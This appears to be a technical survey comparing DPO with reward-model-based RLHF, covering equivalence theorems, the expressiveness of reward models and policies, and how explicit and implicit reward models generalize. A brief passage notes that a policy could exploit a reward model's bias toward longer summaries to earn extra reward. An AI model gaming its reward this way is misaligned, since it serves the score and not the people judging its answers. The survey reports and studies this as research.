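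For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers and people prefer A in 80% of comparisons. The fitted reward gap is $\log 4$, so the policy trained against the reward model makes A four times as likely as B, which gives A a probability of 80%. Direct training must set $\log \pi(A) - \log \pi(B)$ to $\log 4$, which gives the same 80%.

The other theorem restores the reference model, and the scoring function becomes DPO's implicit reward. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy cancels the reference model and gives the policy DPO had already found. This theorem needs an extra assumption, realizability, which means that the policy network can represent the best policies exactly.

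The theorems hold for any set of comparisons, however small or narrow. A shortage of data therefore can't separate the two methods by itself.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for demonstrations. The SPIN method treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison and an answer sampled from the current policy as the loser. With a linear version of the loss, the average update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. The sampled answers contribute nothing on average, because their average term is the gradient of the total probability of all answers. That total is always one, so its gradient is zero.

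### Bad reference models and difficult optimization

The choice of reference model can change what both methods learn. Suppose the preference for A is still 80% and $\beta$ is 1, but the reference model gives A a probability of 10% and B a probability of 90%. The optimal policy under the penalised objective weights A by $0.1 \times 4$ and B by $0.9 \times 1$, so it produces A only 31% of the time, even though people prefer A.

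Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only when this doesn't happen. Their condition is that for every pair in the data,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

In the example, the left side is −2.2 and the right side is −1.4, so the condition fails. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO then optimizes improvement over the reference model rather than agreement with people, and that its loss can fall while the policy still favours the answer people rejected.

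But the two methods still share an optimum in this example. DPO fits the 80% preference by multiplying the reference model's odds of A by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, which gives A the same 31% probability. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy from reinforcement learning also prefers the worse answer, and they regard this as the right balance between reward and drift. Their result shows that both methods can preserve a bad preference in the reference model, and gives no reason to think a separate reward model would remove it.

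The methods could still differ in how easily training reaches the optimum. DPO weights each pair by how badly the policy currently predicts its label. At the start, when the policy equals the reference model, the weight is 0.5. For a pair that A won, it has fallen to 0.1 by the time the policy finds A and B equally likely, so training slows before the policy prefers A. To counter this, Yang and colleagues add a margin to the loss, which pushes the policy to prefer the winner outright. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of real user queries, from 28.9% for DPO to 32.6%. The modified method is still offline and uses no reward model, so part of DPO's shortfall may come from its loss. The main comparison doesn't include PPO, so it can't show how much of the online gain the margin would recover.

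Online training might also make a good policy easier to find without adding information. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku puzzle, which gets easier as more squares are filled in, even though the original clues already determine the solution. Answers labelled by a reward model could act as extra clues. If so, more of them should help, but adding prompts made little difference in their summarisation test.

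### When the two models can express different functions

The equivalence theorems require reward models and policies to have the same expressive power. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when they don't. It assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, and scores each policy by its true reward minus the drift penalty. The outcome depends on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited.

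| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimal policy | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot | Training through the reward model does at least as well | Either method can win |

If only the reward model is too limited, its errors pass to the policy, and DPO avoids them. If only the policy is too limited, the reward model still learns the true reward, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy the network can express. DPO instead fits the comparisons, many of which may be between two poor answers. A limited policy can use up capacity on ordering these correctly that would be better used to make the best answers more likely.

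If the policy and reward model are both too limited and can express the same functions, offline DPO and training through a reward model perform equally well. Online DPO can then beat both methods, but the theory assumes it receives true human preferences on the new answers. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, a reward model labelled those answers, so the theorem doesn't explain their result.

Shi and colleagues tested the predictions with GPT-2 Large, a model of 774 million parameters, and treated an existing reward model for harmlessness as the ground truth. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. Training through the reward model beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, but online DPO won whenever the reward model was limited. In the case where online DPO lost, the reward model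 was the ground truth itself. The experiment therefore shows that a perfect reward model can make up for a limited policy, but not that learned reward models generalize better than policies.

They also use this scheme to explain earlier studies, attributing DPO's win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments to a weak reward model, for instance, and PPO's wins elsewhere to strong ones. Such explanations are easy to find afterwards, because the table includes cases where each method wins. To test the theory, someone would have to measure which network is too limited before comparing the policies. All the results also concern a single distribution of prompts, so they describe how well each method learns a task rather than how well it transfers to new prompts.

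### Why a policy has the harder function to learn

Shi et al. and Swamy et al. both think that a policy is more likely to be limited than a reward model of the same size. A policy writes one token at a time, so it has to estimate how good each possible next token is, assuming it continues well afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the function that gives this value is called a Q-function. A reward model only has to judge the finished answer.

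For the last token of an answer, the Q-value is simply the reward. For earlier tokens, it averages over the ways the reference model might continue:

$$q(\text{token}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{next} \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\,q(\text{next})/\beta}\big]$$

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 3, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The reference model reaches a correct answer half the time after one opening word, and 1% of the time after another. The first opening has a Q-value of $\log(0.5\,e^3 + 0.5)$, or about 2.4, and the second about 0.2. The reward model only has to learn the rule that correct answers earn 3. The policy has to learn how likely the reference model is to finish each partial answer correctly. A different reference model would change these Q-values but not the rule. Similarly, the rule for checkmate in chess is short, but judging a position in the middle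 of a game is hard.

This also explains why treating its policy as a reward model doesn't let DPO avoid the problem. Swamy and colleagues note that a policy and its Q-function can be converted into each other by taking logarithms or exponentials, but getting either one from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. In the exact theory, the reward, policy and Q-function are interchangeable, since each determines the others up to a constant for each prompt. But a learner that trains token by token learns the Q-function, which converts directly into the policy.

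Shi and colleagues turned this into a statistical result for two-token answers. In their setup, the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, with $k \ll d$. The first token's Q-value also depends on the reference model's likely continuations, so it can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of the reward estimate is at most of order $k \log d / n$, while the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$. Both bounds shrink as $1/n$, and the reward model's advantage comes from having fewer features to estimate.

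The size of that advantage in practice is uncertain. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that good reward models can use as few as 4.2% to 7.5% of the features. With 4,096 features, a common size, $k \log d$ is then about 35% to 62% of $d$, which makes the reward model's error two or three times smaller at best, leaving aside unknown constants. The $k \log d / n$ bound is also for an estimator that limits how many features it may use, which is impractical to compute for large $d$. For a practical alternative, the proven bound is of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. That is no smaller than $d/n$ in the range where the lower limit for DPO holds, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the practical method there. In a small experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models did better than DPO's implicit ones as the data shrank, which fits the theory.

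### Searching only among policies with simple rewards

Swamy and colleagues base their own explanation on the limits of the equivalence theorem. With a large network and finite data, many functions can fit the training comparisons equally well. The theorem then shows that both methods have the same set of optimal solutions, but not that training finds the same one with each. Which one it finds depends on the tendencies of the network and the algorithm.

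Large networks trained by gradient descent often find simple functions among those that fit the data, and making a network larger often doesn't increase the number of examples it needs. Researchers disagree about whether this tendency comes from gradient descent or from the network's architecture. Ng and Russell's simplicity argument depends on there being far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies, but developers now often use the same network for both. The argument can still hold if training favours simple functions, whatever the cause, because training then effectively searches a much smaller set of rewards than the network could express.

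Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for the simple reward, so the whole procedure can only produce policies of this kind, while DPO can produce any policy. In the maze, the 400 possible goals give 400 such policies (breaking ties between equally good moves), compared with $4^{400}$ possible tables of directions. In learning theory, a learner is improper when it searches a larger set than the one known to contain the answer. On this view, offline training is improper, and training a reward model first makes it proper.

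Swamy and colleagues prove that training through a reward model gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly while considering only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, if two conditions hold. Reinforcement learning must find the reward model's optimal policy exactly, and the scoring function of the best policy in the restricted set must also count as simple. An offline method that imposed the same restriction would do just as well, but the researchers know of no way to impose it without first training a reward model.

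Offline training also uses gradient descent, so it should have its own preference for simple policies. The hypothesis must therefore assume that this preference doesn't help, because simple policies rarely do well on simple rewards. In the maze, "always turn right" is a very simple policy that reaches few goals, while reaching a given goal may take a complicated set of turns. The assumption is less clearly true of summaries or chat answers, where good behaviour may consist largely of habits such as being brief and answering the question.

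Favoring simple rewards can also do harm. If people's real preferences are complicated, the reward model will miss part of them, and in Shi and colleagues' scheme, DPO does better in this case. Some group preferences can't be represented by any reward. When many people vote, the majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. DPO has the same problem because it uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

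If the hypothesis is right, the online advantage should disappear when preference data is unlimited, when answers are too short to need planning, or when the reward is as complicated as the policy. It should grow on tasks that require longer planning. Swamy and colleagues' tests on summarisation mostly fit these predictions.

The hypothesis concerns how much a model learns from a limited number of comparisons on familiar kinds of prompts. Swamy and colleagues connect it only loosely to unfamiliar inputs, by noting that classifiers that do better on familiar data often also do better on some kinds of shifted data. If the hypothesis is right and this pattern holds for reward models, the reward model would rank better on new prompts because it had learned the task better to begin with, not because it lost less than the policy when the prompts changed.

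## Trained on the same comparisons, does a reward model rank better than a policy?

Explicit reward models seem to rank answers better than policies do on leaderboards, but the gap may have little to do with the kind of model. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B ranked 55% of pairs correctly through its implicit reward, while explicit reward models of about the same size ranked 62% to 70% correctly. However, different developers trained these models on different data.

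### An early comparison with imitation

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper that predates DPO, compared two ways of training language models of increasing size to tell good answers from bad ones. Imitation is supervised fine-tuning on the good answers, while ranked preference modelling trains an explicit reward model on answers ordered from better to worse. Ranked preference modelling did much better than imitation, and its lead often grew with model size. When the data only divided answers into right and wrong, a reward model did about as well as imitation.

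The imitation policy had two disadvantages. It learned only from the good answers, while the reward model also saw the worse ones. The researchers also ranked answers by the policy's average log-probability per token, which favours ordinary phrasing, so a wrong answer in common words can outrank a right answer that contains a rare name. These disadvantages can't fully explain the gap, since the imitation policy did about as well as the reward model on the right/wrong tasks despite them. Askell and colleagues also found that adding an imitation loss to a preference model's training helped it transfer, so learning to generate answers may help a model judge them.

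### Level on familiar data, apart on unfamiliar data

DPO avoids both problems. It learns from the winning and losing answers, and its implicit reward compares the policy with a reference model, which cancels out the effect of how common the phrasing is. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of implicit and explicit reward models under distribution shift. They trained both kinds on the same preference data, starting from each of three instruction-tuned models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B).

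Each model was trained on comparisons from one of three sources. Chatbot Arena has votes by its users, HH-RLHF has human choices between an assistant's answers, and UltraFeedback has choices made by GPT-4. The researchers tested every model on unseen pairs from its own source and on five other datasets, which included chat, summaries and web-based question answering. They tuned the learning rate and training length for both kinds of model, and $\beta$ for DPO, choosing the settings that worked best on familiar UltraFeedback pairs.

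On familiar pairs, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52% of the runs. On the unfamiliar datasets, it was ahead in over 90% of them. Across all the shifts tested, the implicit model trailed by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. The table gives the explicit model's lead in percentage points, first on familiar pairs and then averaged over the five unfamiliar datasets.

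| Trained on | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | +0.7, then +3.0 | −2.1, then +1.0 | −2.3, then +2.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.0, then +4.4 | −3.6, then +2.0 | +1.6, then +4.9 |
| UltraFeedback | +2.7, then +3.6 | +2.6, then +1.3 | −0.1, then +2.8 |

The explicit models' lead over the implicit ones grew on unfamiliar datasets in eight of the nine cases, as the claim predicts. Averaged over the table, both kinds of model ranked about 77% of familiar pairs correctly. On unfamiliar datasets, the explicit models ranked 66.3% correctly and the implicit ones 63.5%. Because the two kinds started level, the explicit models held up better on either scale. They kept 61% of their margin over guessing, compared with 51% for the implicit models, and their error rate rose by 44%, compared with 57%.

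The "over 90%" figure makes the advantage look more uniform than it is, because each run is averaged over five test sets. Lin and colleagues report results for each test set with Gemma 2B, where the explicit model won 11 of 15 comparisons. The implicit model was about a point better when trained on Chatbot Arena and tested on two other chat datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. The explicit model's largest leads were about five points, including when both models were trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar or Chatbot Arena. A few results are also noisy. With Gemma 7B trained on Chatbot Arena, accuracy varied by about three points between repeated runs, more than the explicit model's one-point lead.

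These datasets differ in their prompts, answers and labellers. To separate the causes, Lin and colleagues ran two narrower tests with Gemma 2B. They tested prompt shift by training on comparisons of Reddit summaries and evaluating on comparisons of news summaries, with the same people labelling both. They tested response shift by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts but having two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers and GPT-4 choose the better one in each pair. The explicit reward model ranked better in both tests.

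The prompt-shift test also changed the answers, because a summary of a news article reads differently from a summary of a Reddit post. The table shows that Gemma 2B's explicit model already led by 2.7 points on familiar UltraFeedback pairs, so in the response-shift test only a larger lead on the new answers would count as better generalization.

### Words or meanings

The gap is puzzling because the two kinds of reward model can share the same network, loss and data, and differ only in how they compute the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (Yong Lin worked on both papers) looked for the cause by studying a single training step on one pair. The step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and it also changes the scores of unseen answers.

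An explicit reward model reads its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole answer, a long list of numbers that encodes much of the text's meaning. Suppose the network's representations stay fixed and only the output layer learns. After a step on a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

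Here $h$ is the hidden representation and the angle brackets are an inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The score of $\bar y$ goes up if its representation is more like the winner's than the loser's. The words in $\bar y$ affect its score only through that representation, so an answer that means the same as the winner in different words should also score higher.

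An implicit reward model adds up a term for each token. The same calculation gives a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in the training answer, and each pairing has a coefficient:

$$\rho_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_i = y_j] - \pi(\bar y_i \mid x, y_{<j}) - \pi(y_j \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<i}) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<i})\,\pi(v \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two are the probabilities of each token in the other's place, and the last measures how closely the model's predictions at the two places agree. When the tokens match, the coefficient is positive, so resembling the winner raises the new answer's score. When they differ, the coefficient can be negative, and resembling the winner then lowers the score. This is most likely when each token is probable in the other's place, as synonyms often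 are.

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word reply, and the reference model says "yes" 40% of the time and "no", "sure" and "never" 20% each. If "yes" wins a comparison, the coefficient for "yes" is $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.28 = 0.48$. For "sure", it is $0 - 0.2 - 0.4 + 0.28 = -0.32$. The probabilities sum to one, so making "yes" more likely makes the other replies less likely.

If training continues on comparisons in which "yes" beats "no" until the weight on "yes" has doubled and the weight on "no" has halved, the policy will output "yes" 62% of the time, "no" 8%, and "sure" and "never" 15% each. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, which has fallen from 1 to 0.77 for both "sure" and "never". The policy has learned that people prefer "yes" to "no", but its implicit reward gives "sure" and "never" the same score.

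Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and fixed representations, an implicit reward model stays at exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen answers, however long it trains and however good the representations are. In the same setting, an explicit reward model trained long enough correctly ranks at least the pairs that the best linear boundary between the training winners and losers ranks correctly. These assumptions are restrictive, since real answers are long and developers normally train the whole network, so the researchers trained all the parameters in their experiments.

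The first experiment used short prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. The winning replies agreed, in wordings such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the losing replies disagreed, as in "My judgement: never". The team trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds ranked every pair correctly with the original wordings. They then swapped in paraphrases, such as "My response would be absolutely" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The explicit reward models still ranked 100% of pairs correctly, while the implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly.

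Two per cent is much worse than guessing, so the implicit models nearly always scored the wrong reply higher. The coefficients make this possible, since training on one way of agreeing can lower the score of another. But the test used only two agreeing and two disagreeing paraphrases, which gave the same four pairs for every prompt. The models had also trained on 80 prompts 50 times, with four wordings on each side, which encourages a model to rely on the exact words. Other paraphrases might have given a less extreme figure.

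New prompts made almost no difference in this experiment. The implicit models ranked 2.2% of paraphrased pairs correctly on the training prompts and 1.9% on unseen ones, and they made no errors on unseen prompts with the original replies. Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by Shawn Im and Yixuan Li that implicit reward models can generalize well to new prompts if the replies stay the same. The weakness they found is to response shift, so it bears on the claim about new prompts only to the extent that new prompts bring new wordings in the replies.

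### Does having to generate get in the way?

Earlier researchers had suspected that policies rank badly for a different reason, the generation–verification gap. An implicit reward model is also a policy, so raising its score for a good answer means making that answer more likely. If producing good answers is harder than recognising them, a model that has to learn both should rank worse than one that only learns to recognise them.

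The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment contradicts this explanation. The implicit reward model ranked routes slightly better than the explicit one, although its policy produced no valid routes when sampled once for each training and test prompt. The experiment used networks of ten points, with 1,000 comparisons for training and 200 for testing.

Both results can be true because valid routes are so rare. Ten points can be put in 3,628,800 orders. If the network has a single valid route, 20 of these orders describe it, one for each starting point and direction, so about one random order in 181,000 is valid. If training made valid routes a hundred times likelier, the policy would produce one in about 1,800 answers, and a sample of 1,200 would contain none about half the time. The same increase would be more than enough for the policy to rank routes perfectly, provided that invalid routes gain less.

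A model can therefore learn to judge through an implicit reward without learning to generate, so the generation–verification gap isn't a general explanation for poor ranking. The gap may still cause harm in ordinary language tasks, which one synthetic puzzle can't rule out. The result also leaves open whether the gap explains why policies trained with DPO give worse answers than policies trained online, as Razin and colleagues say it may.

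Another experiment suggests that the way a model computes its score matters. It tested a judge that uses the language model's ordinary output layer. The judge reads the prompt and answer, followed by a question asking whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes". It has the same network and output layer as a policy, but it bases its score on one representation of the whole text. Like the explicit reward model, it ranked all the paraphrased replies correctly. It also behaved much like the explicit reward model on ordinary chat data. Its accuracy was 71% on familiar pairs and 67% on reworded or translated ones, compared with 65% and 60% for the implicit model.

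Razin and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for the gap, using Llama 3.1 8B. The first was that an implicit reward also depends on the representations of half-finished answers, which might make it less accurate. But explicit reward models that averaged the representations over the whole answer did about as well as ordinary ones. The second was the reference model, but the gap remained when they dropped it from the implicit reward.

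### Chat, mathematics and code

To see whether this matters on ordinary data, the researchers trained both kinds of reward model from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set learned from 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and another from 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions from the RewardMATH dataset. They trained every model until it ranked over 99% of its training pairs correctly, so that neither kind fitted the data better. The figures below are accuracies averaged over the six language models and three random seeds.

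| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Unseen pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| | The same pairs, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| | The same pairs, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| | RewardMATH mathematics | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
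| Mathematics | Unseen pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Razin and colleagues sort these tests into token-level shifts, where the wording changes but the meaning stays similar, and domain shifts, where the subject changes. They conclude that explicit reward models are more robust to token-level shifts, while implicit ones do as well or better under domain shifts.

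The chat results support the first half of this less clearly than they seem to. The explicit model led by 10.6 points on familiar pairs and 10.8 on paraphrased ones, and paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by six to seven points. Translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy more than the implicit one's. The explicit model ranks better throughout, but in these rows it doesn't lose less accuracy when the wording changes, unless we measure the paraphrase loss against the margin over guessing. Razin and colleagues reply that unseen pairs from the same dataset already involve new wording, which is why the explicit model leads there too. That is plausible, but it makes token sensitivity a better explanation for poor ranking in general than for poor generalization to unfamiliar data.

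The mathematics results are clearer. After training on RewardMATH, both kinds of model ranked 97% of familiar pairs correctly, but on the mathematics portion of *RewardBench* the explicit model ranked 99% correctly and the implicit model only 52%, barely better than guessing. Razin and colleagues count this as a token-level shift, because both tests concern whether a solution is correct. The problems may well differ too, which would also make the test a prompt shift within mathematics. This result is the best evidence in either paper that an explicit reward model can stay accurate where an implicit one does not.

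The implicit model's wins under domain shift are harder to interpret. Its largest lead, 22 points, comes from chat-trained models on *RewardBench* mathematics. On the same test, implicit models trained on mathematics scored 52%, against 74% for those trained on chat. Training on correct solutions should not remove the ability to recognize them, so the chat-trained models may have been responding to a surface feature that happens to separate right from wrong answers in that test. On the other mathematics test, RewardMATH, the two kinds tied at 59%.

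The implicit model's lead on code is more consistent, appearing after training on either chat or mathematics. Sensitivity to particular tokens may help with code. Both kinds of model gave the two programs in a code pair unusually similar scores, which suggests that the programs differ in only a few places. A bug can be a single wrong token, which might barely change a representation of the whole program.

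### Why one paper's shift favours the reward model and the other's does not

Lin and colleagues found that explicit reward models ranked better under prompt shift, while Razin and colleagues found that implicit ones did as well or better under domain shift. Part of the difference comes from what changed between training and testing. When the prompts went from Reddit posts to news articles, the task was still to summarise and the same people judged the summaries, so a model that had learned what makes a good summary could apply the same standard. Chat comparisons, by contrast, mostly teach what makes a reply helpful, which is little use for judging whether a proof is valid. An explicit reward model may judge helpfulness well and still do little better than chance on proofs, as its 51% on *RewardBench* mathematics suggests.

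On this reading, the explicit model has an advantage only while the standard of quality stays the same. Razin and colleagues' mathematics results fit this reading, because explicit models trained on one mathematics dataset generalized to the other.

But a change of standard can't fully explain the disagreement, because the papers also disagree where their tests overlap. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on *RewardBench*, whose reasoning portion consists of mathematics and code. The explicit model ranked 83% of the reasoning pairs correctly and the implicit one 72%. Razin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, but their implicit models did better than the explicit ones on both mathematics and code. The implicit models did about equally well in the two papers, so most of the difference comes from the explicit ones.

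The amount of training data is one possible cause. Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, and Razin and colleagues sampled 2,000. An explicit reward model may need many varied comparisons before it can judge answers in mathematics and code, and 2,000 chat pairs may not be enough. The papers also used different language models and different settings for DPO. The source of the data matters too, even with a full dataset. When Lin and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit model did better than the explicit one on the reasoning pairs, by 74% to 62%. They had not expected this, and they note that none of their experiments train on reasoning data.

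On familiar chat pairs, by contrast, the explicit model's lead appears to shrink as the number of comparisons grows. It was over ten points with 2,000 comparisons and at most about three with 100,000. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' argument that an explicit reward model needs fewer comparisons to learn a simple reward. To find out whether sample size explains the disagreement, someone would have to train the same language models on increasing amounts of the same data and test them on familiar chat, reworded chat and mathematics.

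### What a ranking test leaves out

Both papers test the policy as a classifier, mostly on answers that other models wrote. The ranking skill it lacked in these tests may not matter much when it writes its own answers.

In the four-word example above, training left the implicit reward unable to distinguish "sure" from "never", but it also raised the share of agreeing replies, "yes" and "sure" together, from 60% to 77%. The policy became a better generator because it needs only one good wording to answer well. Ranking paraphrases poorly is a serious fault when a developer uses the policy to score other people's answers. It is much less clear that this fault makes the policy's own answers worse. Razin and colleagues suggest that DPO may do worse than online training because it relies on superficial token cues, but their experiments don't test this, since they never compare the answers that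 the trained policies write.

A reward model that ranks news summaries better may not lead to a policy that writes better ones. In Lin and colleagues' prompt-shift test, the explicit reward model ranked news summaries better than the policy did. On the same two news sources, though, Rafailov and colleagues' DPO policy wrote better summaries than their PPO policy, the opposite of what the ranking result alone would suggest. The two experiments are small and used different language models, so they don't contradict each other.

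Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the gaps between scores, which reinforcement learning uses. After adjusting for each model's overall spread of scores, Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models usually put more distance between the two answers in a pair than implicit ones did. On familiar chat pairs, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations for the explicit models and 0.81 for the implicit ones. After training on mathematics, the gaps on familiar pairs were 1.60 and 1.38, although the two kinds of model were equally accurate. An explicit reward model could therefore be better for training a policy even when it ranks answers no more accurately.

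Lin and colleagues also compared explicit and implicit rewards for training a policy. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then continued the training online on a separate set of prompts. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a new training pair. The scores came from the explicit reward model in one version and from the DPO policy's own implicit reward in the other. They graded the policies on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following that measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's, adjusted for length.

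| Source of scores | Starting model | After offline DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Online training improved the offline policy by 3.8 points with the explicit reward model and by 1.0 with the implicit one. A reward model that ranks new prompts and answers better would produce this result, and Lin and colleagues interpret it that way. But Gemma 2B's explicit reward model also ranked familiar UltraFeedback pairs better, by 2.7 points, so it might have trained the policy better even without a distribution shift. The implicit reward also had a disadvantage unrelated to ranking accuracy on a fixed test. It came from the same policy that wrote the answers, so the policy's mistaken preferences were likely to affect both the answers and their scores.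 The comparison covers one small model, one benchmark and, as far as the figures show, one run of each kind.

The experiment also compares two judges rather than a judge with a generator. AlpacaEval doesn't score policies separately on familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

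## How well do reward models judge prompts and answers unlike their training data?

The first step in the claim, transfer, only requires a reward model to keep ranking answers well on unfamiliar material, whether or not a policy would do better. The prompts, the answers, the labelers, or the language may differ from those in training, and a reward model can rank well after one of these changes but poorly after another.

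### New prompts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known early test in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which Mukobi and colleagues cited as having shown that reward models generalize. The team trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then had the models rank summaries of news articles. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters matched the human choice on 62.4% of pairs, and one with 6.7 billion matched it on 66.5%. Guessing would match it on half the pairs, and two human labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%.

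The larger model therefore did about as well as another human labeller would, but this doesn't mean it had no room to improve. Suppose all the pairs are equally contested, and each labeller sides with the majority with probability $p$. Two labellers agree when both side with the majority or both go against it:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.669 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.79$$

A judge that always picked the majority's choice would then match individual labellers 79% of the time. But if labellers agree completely on a third of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, that judge would match them only 67% of the time. The larger model had almost reached the limit if the true limit is closer to 67%, but had covered a little over half the distance from guessing to the limit if it is closer to 79%.

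*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested much larger changes than the move to news summaries. The researchers wanted to know whether reward models could judge work that people can't check, such as research beyond human ability. Nobody can test that directly, so they built 69 analogous shifts between training and test data, such as from easy puzzles to hard ones. The reward models were LLaMA language models fine-tuned to choose which of two responses follows an instruction better, so guessing scores 50%. After training on Python programming instructions, a model with 30 billion parameters chose correctly on 84% of questions about US history. After training on easy Raven's matrices, a kind of pattern puzzle, it chose correctly on 75% of much harder ones.

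Clymer and colleagues consider such results misleading. They found that reward models usually prefer the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one whose words the language model predicts better. Low perplexity often accompanies correctness, so a reward model can score well on history without learning to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

Clymer and colleagues tested whether reward models judge if a response does what the instruction asks or if it fits a persona familiar from internet text. They wrote examples in which the response a person might typically give is the wrong one. In a simplified version, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and says not to answer in capitals, even though doing so would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often failed on prompts that offered such rewards for answering incorrectly, and Clymer and colleagues conclude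 that the models tend to learn to judge the persona. Even if judges need few examples because they learn simple rules, they can learn the wrong rule when the training pairs fit both, as ordinary pairs do here.

The team collected the 15 hardest shifts into a benchmark. Several methods that work on the network's internal representations transferred better than ordinary fine-tuning, but they still scored close to chance or worse on six of the 15.

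Clymer and colleagues also tried to separate poor transfer from lack of ability. They divided a reward model's accuracy on the new task by the accuracy it reaches when fine-tuned on up to 650 examples of that task or a cleaned version of it. If the two figures are 75% and 90%, the ratio is 83%. This overstates how well the model transfers, because random guessing would already score 56%. A second measure subtracts the accuracy of picking the lower-perplexity response from the model's accuracy on the new task before dividing. If that shortcut is 70% accurate, the result is 6%, which suggests that the training added little.

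### New answers

A shift in the answers can hurt a reward model more than a change of topic, as Razin, Wang and colleagues found when testing on answers from the policy that the reward model was meant to train. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar weakness in their reward models, which matched people's choices 62% of the time on pairs of summaries written by policies they had trained with human feedback.

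The alternatives did worse on these summaries. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with people's preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised policies, but about 50% of the time on these. The probability that a supervised policy assigned to each summary predicted people's preferences no better than guessing.

Stiennon and colleagues also asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. The larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it described the wrong person doing something, the model picked the original 97.2% of the time. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the shorter version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. This bias toward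 longer summaries lowered the model's average score only slightly, but a policy trained against such a model could earn extra reward by writing more.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on answers from GLM, a family of language models from China, and used them to pick among answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B. Picking from more samples usually gave better results for both GLM and Llama, with some exceptions on graduate-level science and competitive programming. This is a milder shift than the one in Stiennon and colleagues' test, because nobody had trained the Llama model to score well with these reward models.

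### New raters

A reward model could also learn tastes particular to the people who labelled its data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) checked this for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted about 70% of the fifth group's choices, compared with about 72% for the labellers whose choices they were trained on.

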